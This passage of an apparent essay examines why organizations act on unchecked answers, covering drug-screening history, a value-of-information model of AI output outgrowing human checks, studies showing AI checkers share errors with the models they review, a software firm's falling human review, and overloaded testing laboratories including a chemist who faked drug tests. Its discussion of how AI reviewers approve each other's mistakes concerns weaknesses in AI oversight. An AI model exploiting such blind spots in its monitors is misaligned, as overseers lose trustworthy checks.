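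Laboratories that skip these checks save a few weeks but may waste much more of other researchers' time. *Assay interference and off-target liabilities of reported histone acetyltransferase inhibitors* describes how false hits reach reputable journals, and other researchers then use the compounds in their own experiments and cite the results.

### How many drugs came out

The most direct count of the results comes from *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades* (Newman and Cragg, 2020), which traced the origins of 1,881 drugs approved worldwide between January 1981 and September 2019 and found only three that began in combinatorial chemistry. These were the cancer drugs sorafenib, approved in 2005, and vemurafenib, approved in 2011, along with ataluren, approved in Europe in 2014. Vemurafenib is a borderline case because its makers built it up from small fragments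 that they had fitted to the target. Elsewhere in the review, Newman and Cragg count only two truly combinatorial drugs and call one of those "a little speculative".

Three out of 1,881 somewhat exaggerates combinatorial chemistry's failure, because the total includes vaccines and proteins, which nobody would make this way, and drugs from the 1980s that were already in development when the method was new. Newman and Cragg also specialize in natural products, the main rival source of drugs. But they counted generously in one respect, since they included any drug approved in at least one country. Although the method did badly at finding active molecules, it did very well at refining them, and Newman and Cragg consider it unmatched for making and improving variants.

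The count also does not measure high-throughput screening, which can test compounds from any source. *HTS and hit finding in academia* says the HIV drugs maraviroc and nevirapine began as hits in such screens. But it calls the method's history "chequered", because companies invested heavily in screening alongside combinatorial chemistry and genetics but did not get the drugs they expected.

Many large companies also closed their natural-product programmes during the 1990s and early 2000s, which *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* links to the rise of automated screening. Extracts from plants and microbes were slow to work with and often turned out to contain known compounds, while combinatorial libraries suited automated screening. Several companies disbanded or sold their collections. Yet by Newman and Cragg's count, natural products and their close derivatives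 made up about a third of the small-molecule cancer drugs approved since 1981. It is impossible to say how many drugs went undiscovered because of the closures.

### Did screening make drug research less productive?

Eroom's law, the long rise in the cost of each new drug, held throughout this period. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Annual approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 while spending rose, and have roughly doubled since 2010, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases.

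Some people in the industry said high-throughput screening stifled creativity and was partly to blame for the decline. A 2011 review, *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research*, calls both claims myths and presents screening as one proven tool among several.

The timing supports the defence, because screening cannot have caused a decline that began decades earlier. If productivity halved every nine years, it fell about 22-fold between 1950 and 1990, before these methods were widespread, and less than fivefold in the next twenty years. But screening did not stop the decline, which is surprising given how much cheaper it made the first test.

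One explanation is that the expensive failures happen later. *Plate-based diversity subset screening generation 2* notes that the share of projects surviving Phase II trials, the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, has fallen as low as 10% by some measures. A company that doubles its hits sends more compounds towards those trials, but most will still fail there if the hits are no better than before.

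Scannell and Bosley offer a more specific explanation based on what they call predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of compounds matches what their ranking would be in patients. They express it as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Their mathematical model suggests that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often does more good than testing ten times as many compounds.

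Making an assay more predictive can help more than testing ten times as many compounds. Suppose a company tests 1,000 compounds in an assay that has a correlation of 0.4 with benefit to patients, and that both measures follow bell curves. On average, the top-scoring compound will be 1.30 standard deviations better for patients than a typical compound. Testing 10,000 compounds raises this to 1.54, while testing only 1,000 but improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 1.62. Testing 100,000 compounds with the original assay would raise it to 1.75, but would take a hundred times as many tests.

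In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. Finding one good candidate means screening 14 with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9. It means screening 70 with three tests in a row that each have a correlation of 0.6, and a larger share of the candidates that pass are bad.

One hypothesis is that much of the decline came from a fall in predictive validity, meaning how well laboratory and animal tests predict results in people. Animal tests for antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs predicted those results well, so companies found good drugs, which eventually became cheap generics. That left little money in looking for more, and research moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory tests are poor. This explanation is plausible and would account for why faster screening helped so little, but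 it has not been confirmed. Companies almost never directly measure how well test results match results in patients, because they would have to give patients the compounds that failed the test as well as those that passed.

Scannell also blames the decline in drug research productivity on competition from cheap generics and on the end of looser rules that let doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experiment on patients in ways that would horrify people now. The evidence fits the view that screening was a disappointing response to the decline much better than the view that screening caused it.

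### Smaller libraries and DNA tags

Drug companies kept screening but became more selective about what they screened. Newman and Cragg describe a shift from huge combinatorial libraries to focused ones of about 100 to 3,000 compounds, with shapes closer to those found in nature. Companies with large collections can also save a lot of money by screening a well-chosen, varied subset first, because a full screen needs expensive machines, as well as staff and software to store, track and retrieve all the compounds.

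Very large libraries returned in the form of DNA-encoded libraries. In every round of split-and-pool synthesis, the chemist attaches a short piece of DNA to each growing molecule. The finished tag records which building blocks were added and in what order, which solves the old problem of identifying compounds in a mixture. *On-DNA photochemical methods for expanding DNA-encoded library (DEL) chemical space* describes how a laboratory screens such a library by exposing the whole mixture to the target protein, washing away the molecules that do not stick, and then copying and reading the DNA of those that remain.

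Furka cites an estimate that making and screening a million compounds the conventional way costs between $400 million and $2 billion, or roughly $1,100 per compound. A DNA-encoded library of 800 million compounds costs about $150,000 in materials, or $0.0002 per compound. Furka invented the method underlying these libraries, and the comparison is not entirely fair. The DNA figure excludes labour, and the method leaves the company with only traces in a tube, while conventional screening leaves it with separate, purified samples that it can reuse. Even so, the gap is so large that the DNA method would probably still be much cheaper per compound after correcting for these differences.

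The cheap test only shows that a molecule sticks to the protein, not that it stops the protein from working. The tag can interfere, and many chemical reactions would destroy the DNA. Chemists therefore usually have to remake the interesting compounds without the tag and test them individually. DNA tags have made the first test about five million times cheaper per compound, but confirming a result still costs the usual amount.

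*Expansion of DNA-Encoded Library Hits Using Generative Chemistry and Ultra-Large Compound Catalogs* reports that screening billions of compounds is now routine, but that smaller libraries designed for a particular family of proteins also work very well. As the title suggests, chemists now also use AI to propose compounds related to the hits, so screening has begun to add to the number of AI-proposed candidates.

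### How far the comparison with AI holds

A combinatorial library contained more or less whatever its building blocks produced, whereas an AI's proposals have already been selected, which should make the base rate of real hits much higher. The gonorrhoea screen had a hit rate of 0.6%, including false hits. *Non-peptidic Cruzain Inhibitors with Trypanocidal Activity* reports that 12 of 23 compounds chosen using computer models blocked the target enzyme, although mostly weakly. Selection does not always work this well. An earlier computer search for the same enzyme found one inhibitor among 17 compounds.

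A hit is more likely to be real when more of the tested compounds are active. Suppose an assay detects 80% of active compounds and wrongly flags 0.5% of inactive ones. In a library where 0.2% of compounds are active, 24% of the hits are real. In a list where half are active, more than 99% of the hits are real. So the fact that most hits in the 1990s were false doesn't mean that most of an AI's hits are false.

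The second figure assumes that an AI's inactive proposals cause no more interference than the inactive compounds in an ordinary library, which may not be true. Nuisance compounds turn up in computer searches as well as laboratory ones. An AI trained on published hits, some of which were really clumps, could easily learn to propose more compounds that clump. If the assay wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's inactive proposals, about one hit in nine would be false. Repeating the assay would not reveal which ones, but a test by another method could. The cruzain team added detergent to their tests from the start, even though they were testing only 23 carefully chosen compounds.

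An AI's advantage may also shrink at later stages. A model that predicts which molecules will stick to a protein can supply many candidates, but if blocking that protein does not help patients, they will all fail in clinical trials. Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, partly because it was making the most progress in chemistry, which was rarely the slowest step. His forecast predates today's much stronger models, which might also help to design better tests. But better molecules alone would not fix the problem he describes in cancer research. By 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

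## Why an organization may act on unchecked answers

An organization that checks an answer must spend money now and wait for the result. If it skips the check and the answer is wrong, much of the harm may come years later or fall on somebody else. This gives managers a reason to act on unchecked answers even when they know how often those answers are wrong.

Managers may also skip a check because they overestimate the AI's reliability, or because they have correctly worked out that the test costs more than it is worth. These two reasons look much the same from outside. A record of the AI's past mistakes should correct overconfidence, but it will do little about managers who know the error rate and don't expect to bear the consequences. If the test really isn't worth its cost, the decision to skip it doesn't need correcting.

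### When a test is worth its cost

Economists have a rule, called value of information, for deciding whether to buy more evidence. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains it for health systems deciding whether to adopt a new technology. The most that anyone should pay for further research is the chance that the decision is wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong, because even perfect evidence can only remove that expected loss.

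Suppose an AI proposes a new catalyst for a chemical plant. It has a 90% chance of working, which would save $1 million, and a 10% chance of failing, which would do $2 million of damage. Using it untested is worth $700,000 on average. With a perfect test, the company would use the catalyst only if it worked, which is worth $900,000 on average. The test is therefore worth $200,000, the expected damage it avoids (10% of $2 million).

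Real tests make errors, so they are worth less than perfect ones. If a test catches 80% of bad catalysts and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, its value drops to $115,000. Delay lowers a test's value further, and *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty, duration, and cost of chemical toxicity testing* applies the rule to tests that differ in length as well as price. If the imperfect catalyst test takes two months, and each month of delay reduces the saving from a working catalyst by $50,000, the test is worth only about $29,500, and a company would be right to skip it if it cost $50,000.

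The same rule distinguishes the reasons for skipping a check. In each row below, a company can buy a perfect, instant test for $50,000.

| Company's situation | Chance of failure it assumes | Loss it counts | Most it would pay for the test | Buys the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full $2 million at once | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| Failure would do only $100,000 of damage | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | No |
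| Overconfident in the AI | 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| Pays $300,000, and customers bear the rest | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Pays the full $2 million, but in ten years | 10% | $323,000 | $32,300 | No |

The second company is right to skip the test, and the third has made an honest mistake. The last two know the true risk but skip the test anyway, one because someone else would bear the loss and the other because the loss would come years later. The ten-year figure assumes that the company discounts future losses at 20% a year. At 3% a year, the test would be worth about $149,000, and the company would buy it. A manager who expects to leave before the loss occurs may not count it at all.

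Companies that can push costs onto others are also willing to act on proposals that are much less likely to work. If a company bears the full $2 million of damage, using an untested catalyst pays on average only if the catalyst has at least a 67% chance of working. If the company bears only $300,000, a 23% chance is enough. In the earlier example, only 14% of the proposals on the filtered list are correct, which is too few to justify using them untested in either case. Companies may therefore be more tempted to skip checks as AI proposals improve.

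### A model of cheap answers and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this incentive into a model of the whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy on many kinds of task. They arrange all tasks from the easiest to the hardest to automate, and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ scale of AI

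cost to verify = wage × time until the truth is known ÷ checker's experience

In this model, a company gives a task to AI if automating it costs less than the wage it would pay a person. The task counts as verifiable if checking it costs less than the company's verification budget, the most it will pay for a check. A task that an expert could easily check is therefore unverifiable if nobody will pay the expert.

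The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably check. Suppose people can affordably check half of all tasks, and that these are as common among hard tasks as among easy ones:

| Tasks AI can do affordably | Tasks people can affordably check | Measurability gap | Tasks AI can do but nobody will pay to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | −10% | 20% |
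| 80% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first row has a negative gap, even though a fifth of all tasks are ones that AI can already do but people can't affordably check. Catalini and colleagues point out this limitation of the gap, and the last column is a better measure of risk.

They calculate the resulting harm by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that goes unchecked and by how far the AI has drifted from what people intended. If AI does 1,000 tasks, half go unchecked and a tenth of those turn out badly, 50 bad results that look like good ones enter the economy. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray quotes Catalini comparing this to technical debt, the future repair work that programmers create by taking shortcuts.

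### How skipping checks can pay each firm and harm them all

In the model, each firm sets its checking budget by weighing the cost of checks against the share of the harm it has to pay for. This leads to too little checking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each of 100 firms would do $160,000 of harm a year if it checked nothing, and each pays for a quarter of the harm it does. The cost of checking rises faster than the share of output checked, so checking 20% costs $4,000 and checking 80% costs $64,000.

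| Yearly cost per firm | Checks 80% | Checks 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | $64,000 | $4,000 |
| Harm the firm pays for | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| **Firm's own total** | **$72,000** | **$36,000** |
| Harm to others | $24,000 | $96,000 |
| **Total for everyone** | **$96,000** | **$132,000** |

A firm that cuts the share of answers it checks from 80% to 20% saves $36,000 and causes an extra $72,000 of harm to others. If all 100 firms do this, and the harm falls evenly among them, each ends up $36,000 worse off than if they had all stayed at 80%. But a firm that goes back to 80% on its own adds $36,000 to its costs.

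Catalini and colleagues also argue that firms check too little because other firms can use the knowledge that checks produce. If a laboratory publishes evidence that a promising compound merely clumps in water, it may save ten other laboratories from testing the compound, but it pays for the whole test itself. This is one argument for funding some checks publicly.

### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues assume the two cost formulas, and their core model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of AI as given. From these, they derive that the share of tasks AI can do affordably approaches 100% as AI grows, while the share that is both automated and checked cannot exceed what people can afford to check. They also derive that firms spend more on checks when they face more liability or use more AI, and less when the AI is better aligned with what people want.

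The model's algebra is fairly simple, so its conclusions are about as reliable as its assumptions. Catalini and colleagues do not measure either cost and leave a full treatment of liability and AI checkers to a later version of the paper. The model explains how a shortage of checks could cause harm, but it does not show how much harm unchecked AI work is doing.

Some of the model's assumptions fit laboratories poorly. The formula for verification cost includes an expert's wage for the whole time until the truth is known, because the expert remains responsible until then. That is reasonable for an investor who backs a company for ten years, but a biologist can do other work while waiting for cells to grow. The gap also widens only if checking fails to keep up. An assay that gave a reliable answer in a day instead of a month would cut the model's verification cost by a factor of about thirty.

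The model also predicts that checking will get more expensive as AI takes over routine work, because people learn to check by doing that work. If practice time halves, experience eventually halves too, and the cost of each check doubles. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check.

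### Using AI to check AI

An organization that can't afford human checkers may ask a second AI to check the first. Catalini and colleagues argue that this produces false confidence. AI checks get cheaper as computing does, so more work is labeled as verified. But if the second AI has the same blind spots as the first, it will approve the first one's mistakes. The model by Catalini and colleagues includes a penalty for shared errors, but the large size of that penalty is an assumption.

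AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had made them. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of AI answers to medical questions about images, found that every model it tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though the researchers had hidden where the answers came from.

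An organization could use a checker that somebody else built in a different way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking worked better when the checker came from a different model family. The benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. In a smaller experiment, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

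Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to separate these effects. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, they would both accept the same false claim only 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used one method to read models' judgements from their internal activity, and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. At those correlations, two checkers from the same family would both accept 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families would both accept 8.2%. Switching to a different family helps a little, but keeping the same family and halving each checker's error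 rate would help much more, lowering the figure to 4.2%.

The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. With this method, both members of a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A judge with a more unusual design may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of AI judge still tended to make the same mistakes.

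AI checks can still be worth having because they are cheap and catch some errors that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans, so adding more AI reviewers brings in fewer new ideas than adding more people. But 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. An organization will probably catch more mistakes if it adds an AI review to its other checks, but it may well catch fewer if it drops those checks because the AI approved the work.

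The case for an outside check is stronger for a physical proposal, because two models trained on the same published false hits may make the same mistake. A measurement by a different method adds information that neither model had.

### What happened when software output doubled

Software is a good place to test the incentive argument, because AI has already increased output there and companies keep detailed records. Programmers usually have a colleague review each change before adding it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and about 196,000 changes at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling completed changes per engineer within a year.

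The company roughly reached the goal in ten months, and the typical change also got larger. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received at least one written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

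The total amount of human review rose even though these percentages fell. For every 100 changes in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and commented on 39. By April 2026 there were about 310 changes, of which people reviewed about 211 and commented on 65. Over the same period, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Waiting times for all changes at the company recovered after the surge mainly because more changes went through without a human comment. Among changes that did receive one, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours to complete before the surge, more than about 114 hours at its peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026.

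This fits the prediction that organizations check less thoroughly when output outgrows their capacity to check. It does not show that the company was leaving others to bear the consequences. Its managers may have judged, perhaps correctly, that many changes did not need a person's attention. Even before the surge, about half of changes had received only a silent approval, and losing some of those approvals may not matter much. But the company set a target for completed changes and gave no credit for reviewing them well, which is a risky kind of incentive according to the argument.

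### Why the rate of reversals stayed flat

The share of the company's changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, though it should have risen if the missing reviews would have caught many serious faults. In the two weeks after completing an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. Both findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

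The rate of reversals is much weaker evidence about slow or hidden harm, because a company only reverses a change after somebody notices a fault, and people were now reading less of the code. Programmers can also repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it. By April 2026, the average developer was making 2.6 times as many bug fixes as the study's model would predict without the surge, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. According to the study, reversals also miss many defects and service failures, as well as code that will be hard to maintain later.

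The AI reviewers may have caught much of what the human reviewers no longer looked at. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 old changes from public projects, each with a bug that people had since confirmed. A model from February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs in its five most important comments. One from July found 71.9%, including 64.2% of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed. Some of the public code may have been in its training data, which could have raised its scores. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, partly because those bugs were harder to spot without knowing the rest of the project. AI reviewers also did worse on larger changes.

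The software company used its AI reviewers before the July model came out, so they were probably less capable than today's. A company making the same switch now would take a smaller risk, at least with the kinds of bugs that Yang and colleagues tested.

Bad software changes are also unusually easy to undo, often within minutes, so they do less harm and it is reasonable for a company to check less. A doctor cannot take a drug back out of a patient's body, so the flat rate of reversals is weak evidence of how much harm would come from skipping checks on medicines or industrial chemicals.

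### What pushes organizations to check

Organizations often bear the losses from their own mistakes, and then self-interest alone gives them good reason to check. If a drug company is about to spend $30 million on a clinical trial, and there is a 10% chance that an earlier laboratory mistake has made the trial pointless, a perfect recheck is worth $3 million to the company. That is several times the $522,000 that the Assay Guidance Manual estimates for confirming a whole project's hits.

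This protection is weaker when one organization produces the answer and another develops it. A start-up may sell a compound before the expensive trials begin, and a university laboratory may publish a hit and move on to something else. Buyers can protect themselves by repeating the tests before they pay. But buyers who can't tell which answers were checked won't pay extra for checking, so sellers who check will struggle to recover the cost.

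Liability makes an organization pay for the harm it does to others. In the example of the 100 firms, making each firm pay for all the harm it did would raise the share of its output it chooses to check from 20% to 80%. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for expert checks in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the firm responsible. But courts need to establish who caused the harm, which is difficult when the harm appears years later. A start-up with $5 million can't pay for $100 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough.

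Regulators can require experimental checks, as they do with clinical trials for new medicines. This blocks the most dangerous shortcut but leaves many earlier decisions to the organization. Regulators don't normally require a laboratory to confirm a hit before publishing it, or to test a hypothesis before building a research programme on it.

A false result harms a laboratory's reputation only if somebody discovers it. If discovery would cost the laboratory $1 million in lost business but has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is $50,000. A testing shortage lowers the chance of discovery, because laboratories with long backlogs have less time to repeat other people's work.

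These incentives can also lead to too much checking. A company may test more than is good for society if it would take all the blame for a harmful product but keep only a small part of the benefit from a good one. Regulators may also be too cautious if the public blames them for approving a bad drug but not for delaying a good one. Skipped checks and slow approvals are therefore not enough to show whether an organization's incentives are good.

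The incentive argument applies best to organizations that get paid for an answer whether or not it is right. A testing laboratory that charges per sample can be one of these, so the record of overloaded testing laboratories is a more direct test of the argument than the software company example.

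## What overloaded testing laboratories have done

Two American scandals, neither involving AI, show what can happen when a testing laboratory receives more samples than it can properly test. In the 1980s, some laboratories read cervical smears too quickly. In the 2000s, a chemist at a Massachusetts drug laboratory reported results for tests she had never run.

### Cervical smears read in a hurry

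A cervical smear, or Pap test, checks for abnormal cells that could turn into cancer. A doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix and puts them on a slide, which a technician called a cytotechnologist examines under a microscope. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls that before 1988 some technicians were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. At 200 slides in eight hours, a technician has less than two and a half minutes for each slide.

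California already limited technicians' workloads, but the limit was easy to get around. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, a laboratory could not ask a technician to read more than 75 slides a day, but technicians could volunteer for more, and many laboratories paid them by the slide. The president of the state's association of cytotechnologists estimated that about 150 technicians in the Los Angeles area worked two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

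The laboratories were also short of staff. About a fifth of the state's posts for cytotechnologists were empty, and only nine students in the state were training for the job. One laboratory in North Hollywood processed 855,000 smears in a year, which would take about 36 people working 240 days each at 100 slides a day.

In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* exposed these conditions in articles including one headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush." A summary by IRE, an organization of investigative journalists, says the reporting found that about one in four cases of cancer went undetected. Hurried reading cannot account for all of these missed cases. The CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* explains that some smears miss a cancer because the doctor collected no abnormal cells for a technician to find.

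To measure a laboratory's own mistakes, a second reader has to re-examine a random selection of the slides it called normal. The CDC, the US public health agency, gives this formula:

false-negative rate = abnormal slides missed ÷ (abnormal slides missed + abnormal slides found)

If a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and a second reading of the other 980 finds five more, the laboratory missed 5 out of 25, or 20%. The CDC treats a miss rate above 20% as a possible problem and estimates that the lowest achievable rate for reading by eye is 5%.

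The North Hollywood laboratory reread a tenth of the slides it had read as normal and found that it had misread 5% to 6% of them. With 20 abnormal slides found per 1,000, the laboratory would have missed more than 70% of the abnormal ones if every misreading were a missed lesion. It was probably counting minor disagreements as well, which makes its figure hard to compare with those of other laboratories.

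Mistakes could also stay hidden for years. Over four years, three laboratories reported that Loretta Embree's smears were normal. A fourth then found abnormal cells that eventually required surgery, and a pathologist who re-examined the old slides told her that three of the normal results had been wrong. The CDC calculates that a laboratory with a false-negative rate of 25% would miss a lesion three years in a row only 1.6% of the time, but this assumes that the errors are unrelated. The true figure is probably higher, because some lesions are harder to spot than others. Yearly tests protect most women, but they also make it less likely that anyone will discover the previous year's mistake.

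### The limit of 100 slides a day

The US Congress responded with the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (CLIA). The rules under this law allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Unlike California's limit, this one includes slides a technician volunteers to read. The rule, quoted in Roberson (2012), calls 100 an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories from using it as a performance target. The limit is lower for shorter shifts, so someone who reads slides for four hours may examine only 50. Laboratories must also set a limit for each technician and review it every six months.

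Moriarty says regulators chose the original numbers without scientific backing. Later studies found that technicians miss more abnormal slides as their workload rises, which suggests that 100 may be too many. CAP Today reports a later recommendation that a laboratory's technicians should average no more than 70 a day. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), draft standards for New York State, would limit each reader to 80 cervical slides.

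The limit has also been hard to enforce. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff reading too many slides. He found the violations with a calculator, and the laboratories were completely surprised. He estimated that laboratories set the personal limit at the legal maximum for 95% to 99% of technicians, although the rules require them to base it on each person's performance.

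Machines then made the limit harder to apply. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration approved a device that selects parts of each slide for the technician to look at, and allowed technicians to examine up to 200 slides a day with it. Most studies found that technicians examined 30% to 50% more slides with the device. But Michael Henry of the Mayo Clinic said in 2010 that nobody yet knew how the higher workload affected accuracy.

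It is uncertain whether the law reduced errors. Moriarty, who knows the field well, believes that quality has improved since 1988 and partly credits the workload limits, but this is her judgement, not a comparison of error rates before and after the law. Raab, Grzybicki and Zarbo (2007), in *Frequency and outcome of cervical cancer prevention failures in the United States*, found that smear results disagreed with later biopsies in only 0.3% of cases. That is reassuring, but showing a decline would require an earlier figure measured in the same way.

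It is also hard to isolate the effect of the workload limit from death rates. Deaths from cervical cancer had already fallen by 70% in the forty years before the law, largely because women had begun having smears. Since the law passed, laboratories have also adopted better ways of preparing slides and added tests for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers.

Stricter checks could even have done harm. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) describes opponents' concern that the new rules would make cervical smears too expensive for the women at highest risk. The objection was serious because most American women who die of cervical cancer have never had a smear or have not had one in the past five years.

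### A chemist who reported tests she had not run

Annie Dookhan worked for nine years at the Hinton laboratory in Boston, which analysed suspected drugs for the police. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) compares the number of samples she reported with the next most productive chemist's:

| Period | Dookhan | Next-highest chemist |
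|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | about 3,640 |
| 2005 | 8,777 | about 3,640 |
| January to June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

Dookhan reported testing 902 samples in March 2004, including 420 powders, which take longer to test than marijuana. A colleague once reached 595 in a month, but 525 of those were marijuana, so easier samples do not explain Dookhan's higher count.

In August 2012 she told the police that she had skipped required tests and made up the results, a practice chemists call dry-labbing. She had also tampered with some samples to turn negative results into positive ones.

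The laboratory had a second check, but it was much less independent than it looked. After one chemist ran preliminary tests, a second was supposed to confirm the result with an instrument that identifies chemicals, though the first chemist prepared the vials for it. When the instrument's result differed from Dookhan's, the vial could come back to her, and she sometimes altered the contents to match her original answer.

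Dookhan reported 3.8% of her samples as negative, which looked normal because her colleagues' figures ranged from 2.2% to 8.5%. The police mostly sent in substances they had good reason to think were drugs, so a chemist who guessed "drug" every time would have been right more than nine times in ten. Similarly, in the CDC's example of smear screening, a technician who called all 1,000 slides normal without looking at any would be right 97.5% of the time but would miss every lesion.

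### What her supervisors noticed

A supervisor first raised concerns about Dookhan's output in December 2009, when she reported 617 samples. The head of the laboratory, Charles Salemi, considered 150 to 350 a month acceptable. He suggested putting a senior chemist in her room, but his manager, Julianne Nassif, refused and asked for an audit of a month's paperwork instead.

The auditors found missing entries, which Salemi took as a sign that Dookhan was rushing. They did not look at the underlying test data. For one of the samples they reviewed, the first two instrument runs had detected no cocaine and the third had shown a strong signal for it.

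Her colleagues were more suspicious. Michael Lawler, a senior chemist, secretly monitored her chemicals and the microscope slides she threw away to see whether she was doing the tests. When he took his concerns to the union, an official warned him not to damage a young woman's career. Two other chemists reported that she had forged their initials. In May 2011 her managers planned to give her a side project to slow her down, but there is no evidence that they did.

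The following month, the laboratory discovered that Dookhan had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out. Somebody then forged an evidence officer's initials in the logbook to hide this. Nassif and her superior told nobody outside the building for more than five months. During that time Dookhan tested more samples, and she continued to testify in court until February 2012. The full story came out only after the state police took over the laboratory that July and two employees asked to speak privately with the new director.

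In 2017 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dismissed 21,587 cases (*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach*). The American Civil Liberties Union called it the largest single dismissal of convictions in US history, according to CBS News' *Court Formally Tosses Over 21,000 Tainted Drug Cases* (2017). Dookhan had pleaded guilty in 2013 and served a prison sentence.

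The number of dismissals does not show how many of Dookhan's results were wrong, because prosecutors had listed the cases they would not or could not try again, and many of those defendants probably did have drugs. The inspector general also retested samples for which the laboratory had obtained inconsistent results and not disclosed them. A news report quoted by Smith Forensic (2016) says the retests confirmed the laboratory's findings in the "vast majority" of cases. But nobody could tell from the records which of Dookhan's results came from real tests, so none of them could be trusted.

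### How much the backlog explains

The laboratory was overloaded. It tested 43,092 samples in 2006, 29% more than in 1995, while staff numbers stayed flat. Money for overtime usually arrived only in the last few months of the financial year. In June 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* that prosecutors could not rely on a drug certificate unless the chemist testified, so chemists spent more time in court and the backlog grew.

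This is a poor explanation for why Dookhan started cheating. Her output was already more than twice anyone else's in 2004, five years before the ruling. Her colleagues faced the same backlog, and when the ruling took up their time, they reported fewer samples. The simple version of the incentive argument doesn't explain her cheating either, since she earned nothing extra per sample and did not claim pay for her overtime.

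The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General found that the two main causes were weak supervision and the lack of an effective way for colleagues to report their concerns. It concluded that Dookhan was the only chemist at Hinton who had cheated. *Emails Reveal New Evidence of Misconduct at Hinton Drug Laboratory*, by the law firm Wood & Nathanson, disputes this. It points to Sonja Farak, who had also worked at Hinton and whose misconduct at another state laboratory is well documented. Defence lawyers have an interest in showing that the problem was wider, and the Office replies that its investigation covered Farak and the other chemists.

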